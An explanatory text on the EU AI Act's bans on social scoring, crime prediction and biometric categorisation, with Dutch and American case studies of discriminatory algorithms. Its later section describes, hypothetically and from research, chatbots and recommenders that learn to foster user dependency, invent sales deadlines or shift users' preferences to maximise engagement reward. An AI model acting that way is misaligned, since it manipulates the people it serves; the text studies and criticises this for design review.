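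Unfavourable treatment means that people fare worse than others, even if they suffer no particular harm, for example when they are picked out for an extra fraud inspection. Rewarding some people can also be unfavourable treatment of the rest, for instance if a score decides who gets priority for housing. Detrimental treatment involves actual harm. The treatment has to result from the score, but a provider can break the ban before anyone is treated this way, because the European Commission considers it enough that the system is intended or able to produce such a result.

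The ban on social scoring can still apply when officials combine an AI-generated trustworthiness score with their own assessment of other facts, if the AI output plays "a sufficiently important role" in the decision. The Commission doesn't say how important that role must be.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Part of this interpretation comes from a case about ordinary credit scores. In a judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice examined the score produced by SCHUFA, a German company that rates consumers' creditworthiness. The score is a probability that a person will meet their payment commitments. SCHUFA calculates it by assigning the person to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the others have.

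The Court held that this is profiling under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It also held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22, even if a different organisation takes the final decision. Article 22 restricts decisions made without human involvement.

The European Commission says that profiling may count as evaluating people's personal characteristics under the ban on social scoring. It also says the ban can cover unfavourable treatment based on a score even if one organisation produces the score and another uses it. A public authority therefore can't avoid the ban by buying its scores from a private company.

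Even after the judgment, credit scoring is banned only if it also meets the other conditions of Article 5(1)(c). The judgment interprets the GDPR, which predates the AI Act, so the Court could interpret the same words differently in the AI Act.

### Unrelated data and disproportionate treatment

To illustrate the use of unrelated data, the European Commission describes a tax authority that screens all tax returns. The authority may use income and property to select returns for inspection, but not taxpayers' social habits or internet connections. Another example is a labour agency that scores unemployed people to decide who should receive support. Age and education are relevant, but marital status, chronic illness and addiction have no apparent connection with the purpose. Poland abandoned a similar system after it was found unconstitutional. Austria's employment agency developed an algorithm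 to predict people's chances of finding work. Shrishak and Pénicaud report that the prototype discriminated against women, particularly single mothers, and against job seekers with a migration background.

The article's wording concerns where data came from, but the Commission's examples are often about whether the data are relevant. A labour agency might learn an applicant's marital status from its own form, and so use the data in the same context in which it collected them. The Commission would presumably still object that marital status is irrelevant to the need for support. A company could reply that this objection changes the condition set by the article, but an authority might then argue that treatment based on irrelevant data is unjustified and so meets the article's alternative condition.

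It is also unclear what makes data relevant. The European Commission seems to require a connection that one can explain without referring to the correlation. The examples suggest that data must do more than improve the prediction, which might be enough for a statistician, since social habits could well correlate with tax evasion.

To decide whether treatment is disproportionate, an authority compares the seriousness of the consequences with the seriousness of the behaviour. In one of the Commission's examples, a municipality scores residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those with low scores. The score reflects late library books, rubbish left out on the wrong day and too little volunteering. In another, an agency scores families to find children at risk, and takes some children away after minor lapses such as a missed doctor's appointment or a traffic fine. Treatment may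 also be unjustified because it has no legitimate aim.

A system can be banned on both grounds. The European Commission's examples include a system for detecting child-benefit fraud that resembles the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and a system for student housing grants that treats family status and education as signs of fraud.

### A banned welfare score and a lawful credit score

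The following table compares two of the Commission's examples.

| | Banned welfare-fraud score | Lawful credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate the probability that recipients of household allowances are committing fraud | To estimate whether a customer can repay a loan |
| Data | A spouse's nationality or ethnic origin, internet connection, behaviour on social platforms, performance at work | Income, expenses, debts and other financial circumstances |
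| Connection between data and purpose | None apparent | Direct |
| Treatment | Suspicion of fraud for reasons unrelated to the claim | A lending decision that reflects the ability to repay |
| Rules on the data | The agency goes beyond data relevant to the benefit | The lender follows consumer credit law |

Both purposes are legitimate. The welfare agency could lawfully estimate the risk of fraud from data it has lawfully collected that are relevant to allocating the benefit. But a private credit agency would break the ban if it used unrelated personal characteristics to decide on housing loans. A life insurer would also break it if it set premiums using customers' spending data from a bank that were irrelevant to the insurance.

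EU law specifies which data lenders may use. Article 18(3) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires them to rely on relevant and accurate financial information. It forbids them to use special categories of personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, or to obtain information from social networks. The European Commission considers that complying with such a law may keep a scoring practice outside the ban on social scoring. Welfare agencies may have no equally precise rules on which data to use.

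The Commission considers several other private scores lawful. An insurer may charge more if a device in the car shows that the driver speeds, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk. An online shop may offer faster returns to customers who rarely send goods back, as long as everyone else can still use the standard process. The ban doesn't normally affect passengers' ratings of a driver, because these merely add up individual human opinions, but it could apply if an AI system combined the ratings with other information to classify the driver.

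Some of these examples are hard to reconcile. The European Commission accepts that authorities may use data on people's behaviour in refugee camps to make decisions about resettlement or employment, if they follow migration law and the treatment is justified and proportionate. It describes such data as relevant, but whether someone followed a camp's rules seems only distantly related to how well they will do a job, and the Commission doesn't explain the connection.

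When a market surveillance authority investigates, the European Commission expects the provider and the deployer, each within their own responsibilities, to demonstrate that the practice is legitimate and justified. In paragraph 171 of the Guidelines, it asks them to:

- explain how the system works and which types and sources of data it uses;
- show that they collected the data lawfully and process only data related to the context in which they use the score;
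- show that the system performs as intended;
- justify any unfavourable treatment as proportionate.

This could help authorities considerably, since the people being scored rarely know what went into the score. But the article does not assign the burden of proof. A company facing a fine could argue that non-binding guidelines can't shift the burden, and only a court can decide whether they can.

### Predicting crime from who someone is

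Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if they do so solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Under Recital 42, authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. The recital lists examples of characteristics that cannot be the only basis for such a prediction, including nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

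Profiling has the same meaning here as in the GDPR, and it covers the use of a group profile against an individual. For example, an AI system might build a profile of a typical terrorist from data on past offenders. Police who apply that profile to a particular traveller are profiling the traveller.

The European Commission recognises that crime prediction can help police forces with few resources. Its concern is that predictions from historical crime data may reinforce existing biases and overlook a person's circumstances. It gives three examples of systems that would probably or normally be unlawful:

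- a police system that predicts terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status;
- a tax authority's system that predicts criminal tax offences from double nationality, place of birth, number of children and opaque inferred data;
- a police tool that rates children's risk of violent and property offences partly by the risk scores of their siblings, friends and parents.

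The tax system would also count as social scoring, because it uses data from unrelated contexts to single people out.

### What "solely" leaves open

The article expressly excludes from the ban systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The European Commission mainly has in mind cases where there is already a reasonable suspicion. For example, if the police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they discussed buying weapons in online chat groups, officers may use AI to combine number-plate records with information about places.

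The word "already" requires the human assessment to begin with facts about a crime. If the system first produces a list of names from a profile and an officer then looks through it, the assessment did not begin that way, so the officer's signature on the list would not be enough to meet this requirement.

Other combinations may also take a system outside the ban, because "solely" allows for elements beyond profiling. To prevent evasion, the European Commission requires these elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful", and leaves the details to case-by-case assessment. A police force that added the weather to a profile based on nationality would plainly not meet this requirement. An old arrest that never led to charges is a harder case, because it is a verifiable fact about the person but isn't clearly linked to any offence the system is predicting.

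On human review, the Commission refers to the 2022 judgment *Ligue des droits humains*, which concerned automated screening of air passengers. The Court of Justice required staff to review every match individually, using objective criteria, to catch false matches and prevent discrimination. The judgment interprets the directive on passenger data, not the AI Act, but courts may expect similar review under the Act.

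The exclusion still permits some tools that use personal characteristics extensively. The European Commission accepts that a judge deciding on pre-trial detention may use a risk tool that considers age group, social behaviour, income and employment status, alongside data on criminal history. This is lawful because the judge assesses whether there are valid legal grounds for detention and uses the tool only for support. If the judge tends to follow the score, the decision may differ little in practice from one based on the profile alone. The human oversight that the Act requires for high-risk systems is supposed to prevent such deference.

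### Places, companies and lesser offences

Shrishak and Pénicaud stress that Article 5(1)(d) does not ban all predictive policing. The police may still use AI to predict where burglaries or knife crime are likely. Shrishak and Pénicaud point out that such systems learn from historical data and may repeatedly send patrols to the same neighbourhoods, which can perpetuate discrimination even though the system never assesses an individual. If the police then use a neighbourhood's score when they profile someone who lives there, the system becomes person-based and the ban may apply.

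The ban also doesn't normally cover predictions about companies, though it can cover predictions about sole traders. Predictions of administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations, are normally outside the ban too. But a government can't avoid the ban simply by calling an offence administrative, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law. The courts look at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, as well as how national law classifies the offence.

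The ban on crime prediction applies to private organisations when they act for the police or have a legal duty to assess the risk of particular crimes. A bank that screens customers for money laundering has such a duty, and the European Commission considers its system lawful if it follows the anti-money-laundering rules on data and human verification. The ban generally doesn't cover a shop that profiles customers to protect its own financial interests, as long as the system's purpose isn't to predict crimes.

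### Sorting people by biometric data

The Act defines biometric data as data produced by the technical processing of people's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their faces or the way they walk. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise individuals by such data to work out their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation.

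Categorising people is different from identifying them. If an advertising screen guesses a passer-by's age without knowing who she is, that counts as biometric categorisation. The ban does not apply, because its list of characteristics does not include age. Sex and disability are not on the list either.

The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses photos on a social media platform to guess users' political orientation and send them targeted messages. Other examples are systems that providers claim can detect people's race from their voice, or their religion from their face or tattoos. Since these examples refer to what providers claim, a provider can't defend such a product by showing that it doesn't work. A useless system could still lead a business to turn away customers it wrongly believes belong to some group.

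The definition of biometric categorisation excludes sorting by clothes and accessories, so a camera system that recognised headscarves or crosses would fall outside the ban even if its owner wanted to know people's religion. The European Commission also considers that the ban doesn't cover a system that sorts people by skin colour, as opposed to race. That distinction makes sense for a medical tool that diagnoses skin cancer, but less so for a nightclub that uses skin colour to decide whom to admit, where one could argue that the system is inferring race. Equality law would apply to the nightclub whether or not Article 5 bans its system.

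One of the two main exceptions covers features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. An online shop's filter that shows customers how glasses would look on their face could qualify. Targeted political advertising does not, since the platform has no technical need to infer users' politics from their faces.

The other exception allows developers and police to label or filter biometric datasets that were lawfully acquired. A developer may need to label faces by ethnic group to check that the training data represent every group, and without this exception the ban could make it harder to prevent discrimination. The police may also filter images by features such as age, scars or tattoos to identify victims of child sexual abuse.

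Emotion recognition and live facial recognition can also produce discriminatory results. Recital 44 adds that emotion recognition is a concern at work and in education because of the imbalance of power there. Recital 32 adds that live facial recognition by the police carries greater risks because officers may act on a match at once, with little chance to check it.

Shrishak and Pénicaud criticise the emotion recognition ban for covering only workplaces and education, although there is no good scientific evidence that the technology works anywhere. Even at work, the ban may not cover systems that infer emotions from text. The European Commission places systems that infer emotions without biometric data outside the ban, and the wording of a chat message is not biometric data. Yet in May 2026, Italy's data protection authority cited both the GDPR and the AI Act when it warned the startup Myndoor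 about a plug-in that inferred employees' stress from chat messages, according to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026).

### When a known bias becomes exploitation

Disadvantaged people may fare badly under an AI system even if nobody meant to target them. In paragraph 110 of the Guidelines, the European Commission considers when this amounts to exploiting their social or economic situation, which Article 5(1)(b) bans. It treats three situations differently:

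- **Inadvertent bias.** Biased training data cause a system to affect disadvantaged people disproportionately. This is not automatically exploitation, because the system doesn't specifically target them.
- **Targeting.** The design deliberately singles these people out, or the system targets a proxy, such as a postcode, that closely correlates with a protected characteristic. The Commission treats this as comparable to direct discrimination.
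- **Known bias.** The provider or deployer knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against people in a specific social or economic situation and that significant harm is reasonably likely, but doesn't take appropriate corrective measures. The Commission counts this as exploitation.

The discrimination must therefore be unlawful under some other rule, and knowledge of a statistical imbalance is not enough. The EU's equality directives do not prohibit discrimination against people for being poor, so an authority would usually need national law or a connection with a protected ground. Such a connection is often plausible. The Commission notes that a system exploiting socio-economic data may disproportionately affect ethnic minorities.

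Leaving a known bias uncorrected isn't enough to breach Article 5(1)(b). The exploitation must also materially distort people's behaviour, and the harm must follow from that behaviour. Suppose a lender knows that its model unlawfully rejects applicants from an ethnic minority living in poor districts. The lender's decision harms the applicants, but their own behaviour hasn't changed. Paragraph 110 doesn't address this problem, and on the wording of the article, the lender's conduct seems to be a matter for equality law.

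The paragraph is easier to apply where a system influences what people do. If an advertising model has learned to show ruinous loans mostly to people in debt, and the company finds out but keeps it running, people may borrow because of what the system shows them. Shrishak and Pénicaud suggest another case, a chatbot that exploits someone's socio-economic status and gives them wrong or no information about means-tested benefits. A person who doesn't claim as a result has arguably changed their behaviour, and may end up in financial difficulty.

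A rule that depends on what a company knows also discourages testing for bias, since a company that tests and finds a problem has more to fear from the rule than one that never tests. The chance of learning about the bias anyway, from complaints or journalists, reduces this incentive, as does the legal duty to look for bias that providers of high-risk systems will have.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

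EU equality law covers much of what Article 5 leaves out, mainly through two directives. Directive 2000/43 prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in employment and in other fields such as education, social protection and access to goods and services. Directive 2000/78 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment and occupation. Separate directives cover sex discrimination.

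The two directives define direct discrimination in Article 2(2)(a) and indirect discrimination in Article 2(2)(b), according to *Country report Non-discrimination* (Camas, 2026), which covers their application in Spain. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

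A recruitment program that deducts points for being over 50 discriminates directly. If it deducts points for a long gap since the applicant's last qualification, and this mostly hurts older applicants, the discrimination is indirect. The employer may then try to justify it by showing that the job requires recent training. Indirect discrimination does not require intent, so it better describes many biased models, which pick up proxies from data without being told to disadvantage a group.

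The bans and equality law overlap, but each covers cases the other doesn't. Equality law covers biased systems that Article 5 permits, such as the CV-sorting program described earlier. The ban on social scoring can protect a resident whose municipality cuts their benefits over late library books, even if they don't belong to a protected group. The ban could also help where the equality directives have gaps. Directive 2000/78 doesn't apply to an insurer that penalises customers for their age or religion, for example, but an AI-generated score with that effect could be social scoring if the treatment is unjustified.

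Equality law also works differently in practice. People usually invoke it after they have been disadvantaged, and they must first present facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The employer or service provider must then prove that there was none. A rejected applicant who sees only a refusal letter may struggle to present such facts, because evidence of indirect discrimination often consists of statistics about how other people fared.

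### Data governance for high-risk systems

Many systems that fall just outside the bans are high-risk, and the Act tries to prevent discrimination by regulating how providers build them. These include systems for credit scoring, for deciding on public benefits, and for recognising emotions outside work and education. They also include police tools that assess someone's risk of offending without relying solely on a profile, and biometric systems that infer sensitive characteristics but are not banned by Article 5(1)(g).

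Article 10 of the Act requires the data used to train, validate and test these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article sets no numerical limit on how unequal the results may be, so a provider could follow a sound procedure and still produce a model that an equality court finds discriminatory.

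The European Commission believes that complying with the high-risk requirements may also help providers and deployers avoid unlawful social scoring. This is plausible when the problem is poor-quality data, but less so when the data is irrelevant. A welfare agency could have accurate and representative records of its clients' internet connections, and a score based on them would still be unlawful because the agency had no good reason to use them.

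Some systems fall outside both categories. For example, an algorithm that rates only the crime risk of places doesn't fit the high-risk category for systems that assess an individual's risk of offending. People affected by such systems have to rely on equality law, data protection law and the rules that govern the police.

### How equality bodies and scholars judge the division

Shrishak and Pénicaud wrote their handbook with equality bodies from Belgium, Finland and Portugal, and interviewed representatives of equality bodies and civil society organisations. They see the bans as useful but incomplete. They worry mainly that the Guidelines are ambiguous, and they expect organisations to decide in doubtful cases that their own systems are permitted. They call this "de-risking", a term from the legal scholar Xenidis. Organisations can be similarly tempted to classify a system below high-risk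 to avoid the requirements for that category.

An organisation may also deny that its software is an AI system. Shrishak and Pénicaud fear that public bodies will use this argument for automated decision systems that pose the same risk of discrimination, and they urge equality bodies to interpret the definition of an AI system without regard to technique. This seems a serious concern for welfare scores in particular, because using a fairly simple statistical formula can be just as unfair to people as using a complex model, but the ban on social scoring applies only to AI.

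They leave open whether "exploitation" in Article 5(1)(b) could include indirect discrimination, and advise equality bodies to draft guidance on the question for market surveillance authorities. They also want equality bodies to use existing discrimination case law to help decide when harm is significant. If authorities accepted both suggestions, point (b) would overlap more with equality law than it now does under paragraph 110. The requirement of distorted behaviour would still apply.

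The division also affects what expertise each body needs. Market surveillance authorities will have to assess harm to fundamental rights, and Shrishak and Pénicaud expect them to need advice on equality. Equality bodies will need new expertise to monitor scoring practices that go beyond discrimination law. In her 2025 report for the same project, Xenidis found that public authorities often lacked awareness of discrimination risks and gave too little information about their systems, and that victims had difficulty accessing justice.

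A practical guide followed in September 2026. It gives equality bodies a method for identifying algorithms that contribute to discrimination and finding possible remedies, according to *Avrupa'da ayrımcılığa katkıda bulunan yapay zeka sistemlerinin tespiti için rehber hazırlandı*, a report on the launch by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The method may help with cases under equality law, where proof is often the main obstacle, but the uncertainties in Article 5 will remain until authorities and courts decide cases.

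## Concept stage: how the choice of goal and data builds in harm

The choice of goal and data determines much of what an AI system later does to people, because training adjusts the system toward whatever serves that goal. The choice can look like routine product planning, and people can make it without mentioning manipulation or ethnicity.

### A thirty-day engagement goal

Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot and measures success in minutes of use. To use invented figures, a typical user spends 20 minutes a day with the chatbot if it replies honestly. If its replies foster attachment, for example by hinting that it misses her, she finds this odd at first and spends only 15 minutes a day with it for ten days, then 40 minutes a day for the next twenty. The honest replies score higher if the company counts only the first ten days, but the replies that foster attachment score higher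 if it counts all thirty.

| Period | Honest replies (total minutes) | Replies that foster attachment (total minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 15 |
| 10 days | 200 | 150 |
| 12 days | 240 | 230 |
| 13 days | 260 | 270 |
| 30 days | 600 | 950 |

Honest replies do better over any period up to 12 days, and replies that build attachment do better over longer periods. The user and the replies are the same in every row, and the goal doesn't mention attachment.

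In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect reward, one can write such a goal as the expected total reward over time:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here π is the system's policy (its rule for choosing replies), r₁ is the reward on the first day, measured in minutes of use, T is the number of days, and E is the average over users and chance. If T is 1, the chatbot can only get a high reward by suiting the user as she is today. If T is 30, today's reply also affects how she behaves later, so a policy can get more reward by changing her first.

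A long period also has advantages. A company that counts only today's minutes may end up showing people sensational material that they soon tire of, whereas a thirty-day total would fall when they lost interest. But that total is the same whether a user returns because the chatbot helps her or because she has become dependent on it.

Sales goals can create the same incentive, but measuring sales over a shorter period may not remove it, because pressure can work within a single conversation. A shopping assistant rewarded for the money spent per conversation can score well by finding what the customer needs or by inventing a deadline. A longer period might even help here, if the company subtracts refunds and notices when customers don't come back.

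### Recommender systems that shift preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this incentive in the software that chooses which posts, videos or products people see. They represent a user's preferences at each step by a list of numbers, u, and each item by another list, x. Multiplying the two gives the item's value to the user, which is high when the item matches her preferences. The long-term goal then becomes:

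J(π) = E[u₁·x₁ + u₂·x₂ + … + u_T·x_T]

A recommender can increase this sum by choosing items that match people's existing preferences, or by shifting those preferences, because what people see today influences what they like tomorrow. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people who strongly hold them engage more. Ordinary engagement measures do not penalize this shift, so a recommender that replaced all of someone's preferences would still score well as long as she stayed engaged.

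The researchers tested this on simulated users, since nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. All the users started with similar preferences. At two other points in the range of possible preferences, users chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. Preferences changed according to a model from economics, in which people move towards preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement, a second to maximise total engagement over the long term, and a third to do the same as the second but with a penalty for shifting users' preferences.

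| Value of the recommended items, judged by | Immediate goal | Long-term goal | Long-term goal with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The preferences users would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender with the long-term goal produced about 31% more engagement than the one with the immediate goal. But judged by users' initial preferences, the items it recommended had a slightly negative value. The recommender with the immediate goal also shifted users' preferences, though much less, so optimizing over a shorter period reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

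Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender partly on the two lower measures, so its good results on them are unsurprising. It also lost about 30% of the engagement that the unpenalised long-term recommender achieved. They call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

They propose that designers estimate such shifts before release, using a model of users trained on past interactions. In their test, the estimated combined score for the unpenalised recommender was too high (8.91, when the true figure was 6.33), but it was still correctly below the penalised recommender's score. This suggests that a team could compare possible goals before exposing anyone to them, although the method requires assumptions about how people choose between items.

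The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive. They acknowledged that real users are more complicated and that nobody had measured how much such manipulation happens in practice. The experiment is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weak evidence of how strongly real platforms act on it. A system that learns from users' ratings can face a related incentive during training.

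### The objective and the intended purpose

The European Commission's Guidelines (paragraph 82) distinguish the "objective" of distorting behaviour, which can bring a system under the ban on harmful manipulation, from the system's "intended purpose". The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider, the deployer or the system itself may pursue a manipulative objective, but providers rarely declare one.

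A companion app's documentation might therefore state the app's purpose as emotional support, while its developers train it to maximise thirty-day use. An authority that read only the documentation would miss this incentive. It would do better to ask for the reward definition and the results of any internal experiments.

The European Commission gives the example of a multipurpose chatbot designed to exploit users' emotional dependency or other vulnerabilities in advertisements, pushing them into very harmful financial decisions. It considers this technique a design feature that objectively aims to influence purchases, so the objective is clear regardless of the documentation.

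Maximising minutes of use is harder to classify. Many lawful products have this goal, and it doesn't require anyone to make a worse decision. The case for calling the objective manipulative would be stronger if the team had seen figures like those in the first table and still chosen the thirty-day goal, because the team could then hardly argue that the attachment was unforeseeable. Even so, 40 minutes a day with a chatbot is not significant harm by itself.

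### Health costs in place of health needs

Discrimination can enter through the target variable, the quantity a model learns to predict. Teams often can't measure what they care about, so they have the model predict something they have records of instead.

A well-known example comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals decide which patients should get extra support for complex health needs. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

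The researchers used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital to compare the health of patients from each group who had the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for consideration, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that if equally ill patients had had the same chance of qualifying, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified, rather than 17.7%.

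The cause was the choice of costs as the target. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients, largely because they had less access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the algorithm's manufacturer, the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

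Counting illnesses is closer to the programme's purpose, but it may still understate the needs of people who see a doctor less often, because they receive fewer diagnoses.

If a hospital in the EU used such an algorithm, Article 5 might well not apply. Medical spending is related to medical care, so an authority relying on the ban on social scoring would have to argue that the algorithm disadvantaged patients without justification. The rules on indirect discrimination seem a better fit, because Directive 2000/43 covers health care.

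### How DUO chose its risk criteria

The Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the Dutch public agency that pays student grants, built a disparity into its address checks without training a model. Grants are higher for students who live away from their parents, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk score to help decide whose address to check.

*Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report on preventing bias that DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, gives the most detailed account of the score's origins. In 2007, investigators in the Twente region told DUO's predecessor that they often came across students who falsely claimed to live away from home. In a pilot project, the agency proposed warning signs, the investigators checked students who showed them, and the two refined the list together. The first list included living close to one's parents, living far from one's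 college, sharing an address with many other registered people, and moving at certain times.

Staff chose the signs from experience and "common sense", and by looking through lists of students for patterns. In one pattern, two families registered their children at each other's address. By 2010 staff had settled on three criteria: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. They set the weights using data on 934 students. Algorithm Audit could find no documentation of how DUO had put together the comparison group. If investigators had picked those students by hand, the groups they already suspected could have received higher weights.

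The result was a simple points system. Students in lower vocational education, younger students and students registered near their parents received more points, up to a total of 180. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. DUO staff then went through the list and decided who should get a home visit. A contractor carried out the visits and sometimes questioned neighbours. If DUO concluded that a student did not live at the registered address, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

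DUO had some reason to think the system worked. Random checks in 2014 and 2017 found misuse in 3.6% and 3.8% of cases, while the risk-based process found it in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. But these figures reflect both the score and the staff's own selection, so they don't show that each criterion was useful. In the random samples, Algorithm Audit found a consistent link with misuse only for certain distances, not for age or education.

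This negative result is uncertain. The samples of 387 and 293 students included only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, so they could easily have missed a real link. Algorithm Audit recommends a larger sample. Equality law still requires DUO to justify its criteria, which it had not properly tested.

### The disparity in the student checks

None of the three criteria refers to a student's origin. But in June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had defended in these cases had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer are not a representative sample of those checked, so this figure was a reason to investigate but could not show how large the problem was.

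DUO had no data on students' origins. The national statistics office later supplied figures for groups of students, and Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to compare students who had a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin. The table gives the results for 2014.

| Step in the process | How often this happened to students with a non-European migration background, relative to students of Dutch origin |
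|---|---|
| The score labelled them high risk | 2.0 times as often |
| Staff selected them for a home visit | 6.2 times as often |
| They received a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times as often |

The score therefore explains only part of the disparity. Even among students labelled high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background for a check. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but suggests that their instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student houses from home visits.

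The score's own contribution came from proxies. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort 214,599 students from 2014 into groups without using data on origin. In the group most often labelled high risk, 50% of students had received that label, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. Students in this group were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. In the group least often labelled high risk, all of them university students, the figures were 3% and 10%.

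Nobody knows whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often. DUO found many cases among them, but it also checked them far more than other students, and the random samples were too small to settle the question.

The criteria had been public since 2012, but Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about possible bias in them. In 2019, after the scale of the childcare benefits scandal became clear, DUO checked whether the score discriminated directly and concluded that it didn't, but it seems not to have considered indirect discrimination. However, the education ministry later accepted that it and DUO had not responded adequately to earlier signs of trouble.

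### The official response

The education minister stopped the risk-based checks in June 2023 and hired the accountancy firm PwC to investigate. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), PwC concluded that the system had led indirectly to discrimination, and that officials had added to it by checking more students in areas with many immigrants. The minister apologised in March 2024.

That October, a Dutch court ruled in one student's case that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, because it had selected the student through indirect discrimination. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled its decision. Two weeks later, the education minister announced in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the old process since 2012.

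The ministry expected this to benefit about 10,000 people and set aside €61 million, including €14 million for administration. The minister acknowledged that some of the money would go to people who had deliberately cheated, but saw no lawful way to separate them from the others because the evidence was inadmissible in every case. Ad Valvas' *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) reported that the first few dozen students would share €200,000.

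The Dutch data protection authority also found the use of the algorithm discriminatory and therefore unlawful, according to the technology magazine Computable. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports that the authority found no objective justification for the criteria and counted about 21,500 students who were checked between 2013 and 2022.

DUO now selects students for home visits at random, which treats everyone alike but uncovers less misuse per visit. At the rates found in 2014, 100 random visits would uncover about 4 cases of misuse and disturb 96 students needlessly, compared with about 39 cases and 61 students under the old process.

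In 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism nevertheless advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services and check either everyone or people chosen at random. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* adds that the commission criticised DUO for not examining alternatives to the algorithm enough. The government has not ruled out profiling. DUO is developing a new system, and the education minister has promised an independent review before DUO uses it.

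### Whether the profile was an AI system

The AI Act could not have applied to the original checks, which ended before it became law. But it still matters whether a similar points system would count as an AI system today.

Algorithm Audit says that the profile was a rule-based algorithm and that DUO used neither a self-learning algorithm nor AI. Holstege and colleagues, some of whom work for Algorithm Audit, list the AI Act among the laws that prohibit this type of risk profiling, but they don't explain how the profile would meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

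DUO's profile probably was not an AI system. The definition depends on inference, and Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. The profile only added up points from a fixed table. One could argue that people did not define the rules alone, because DUO took its weights from data, but any inference had taken place years earlier in a separate study. If DUO had trained a model on past checks using the same three criteria, that model probably would have been an AI system, though the students might not have noticed any difference.

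Even then, the ban on social scoring would not clearly apply. DUO scored everyone who received the grant on a particular day, using their current education, age and address, but the ban requires data that cover a period of time.

Using data from an unrelated context can also turn a score into banned social scoring, and a team makes that choice when it lists the inputs. A student's distance from their parents is obviously related to a claim to live away from them, but the relevance of education is less clear. Although a student finance agency has good reason to hold education data, the European Commission, in its student housing example, rejects it as a sign of fraud, so an authority could still call the treatment unjustified.

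Vocational students could benefit from this. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) points out that they too were more likely to be flagged, and EU equality law does not protect people from discrimination based on their type of education.

### Questions for a design review

A team can ask the following questions before it trains anything. The Act does not prescribe them, but they follow from the cases of the chatbot, the recommender, the hospital algorithm and DUO. The question about protected groups can be hard to answer because organisations often lack the data. The Dutch audit avoided this problem by using statistics on groups of students, which did not reveal any individual's origin.

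| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Over what period does the team add up the reward, and would a different period favour different behaviour? | A strategy that loses users' time at first and gains it later |
| Could the system score higher by changing what users want or how they feel? | Nothing in the goal counts against such a change |
| Would users value the results by the preferences they had at the start? | High engagement, but little value by their initial preferences |
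| Does the goal match the intended purpose in the documentation? | "Emotional support" in the documentation, minutes of use in the reward |
| What does the target variable stand in for, and is the connection equally close for every group? | Spending that understates illness among people with less access to care |
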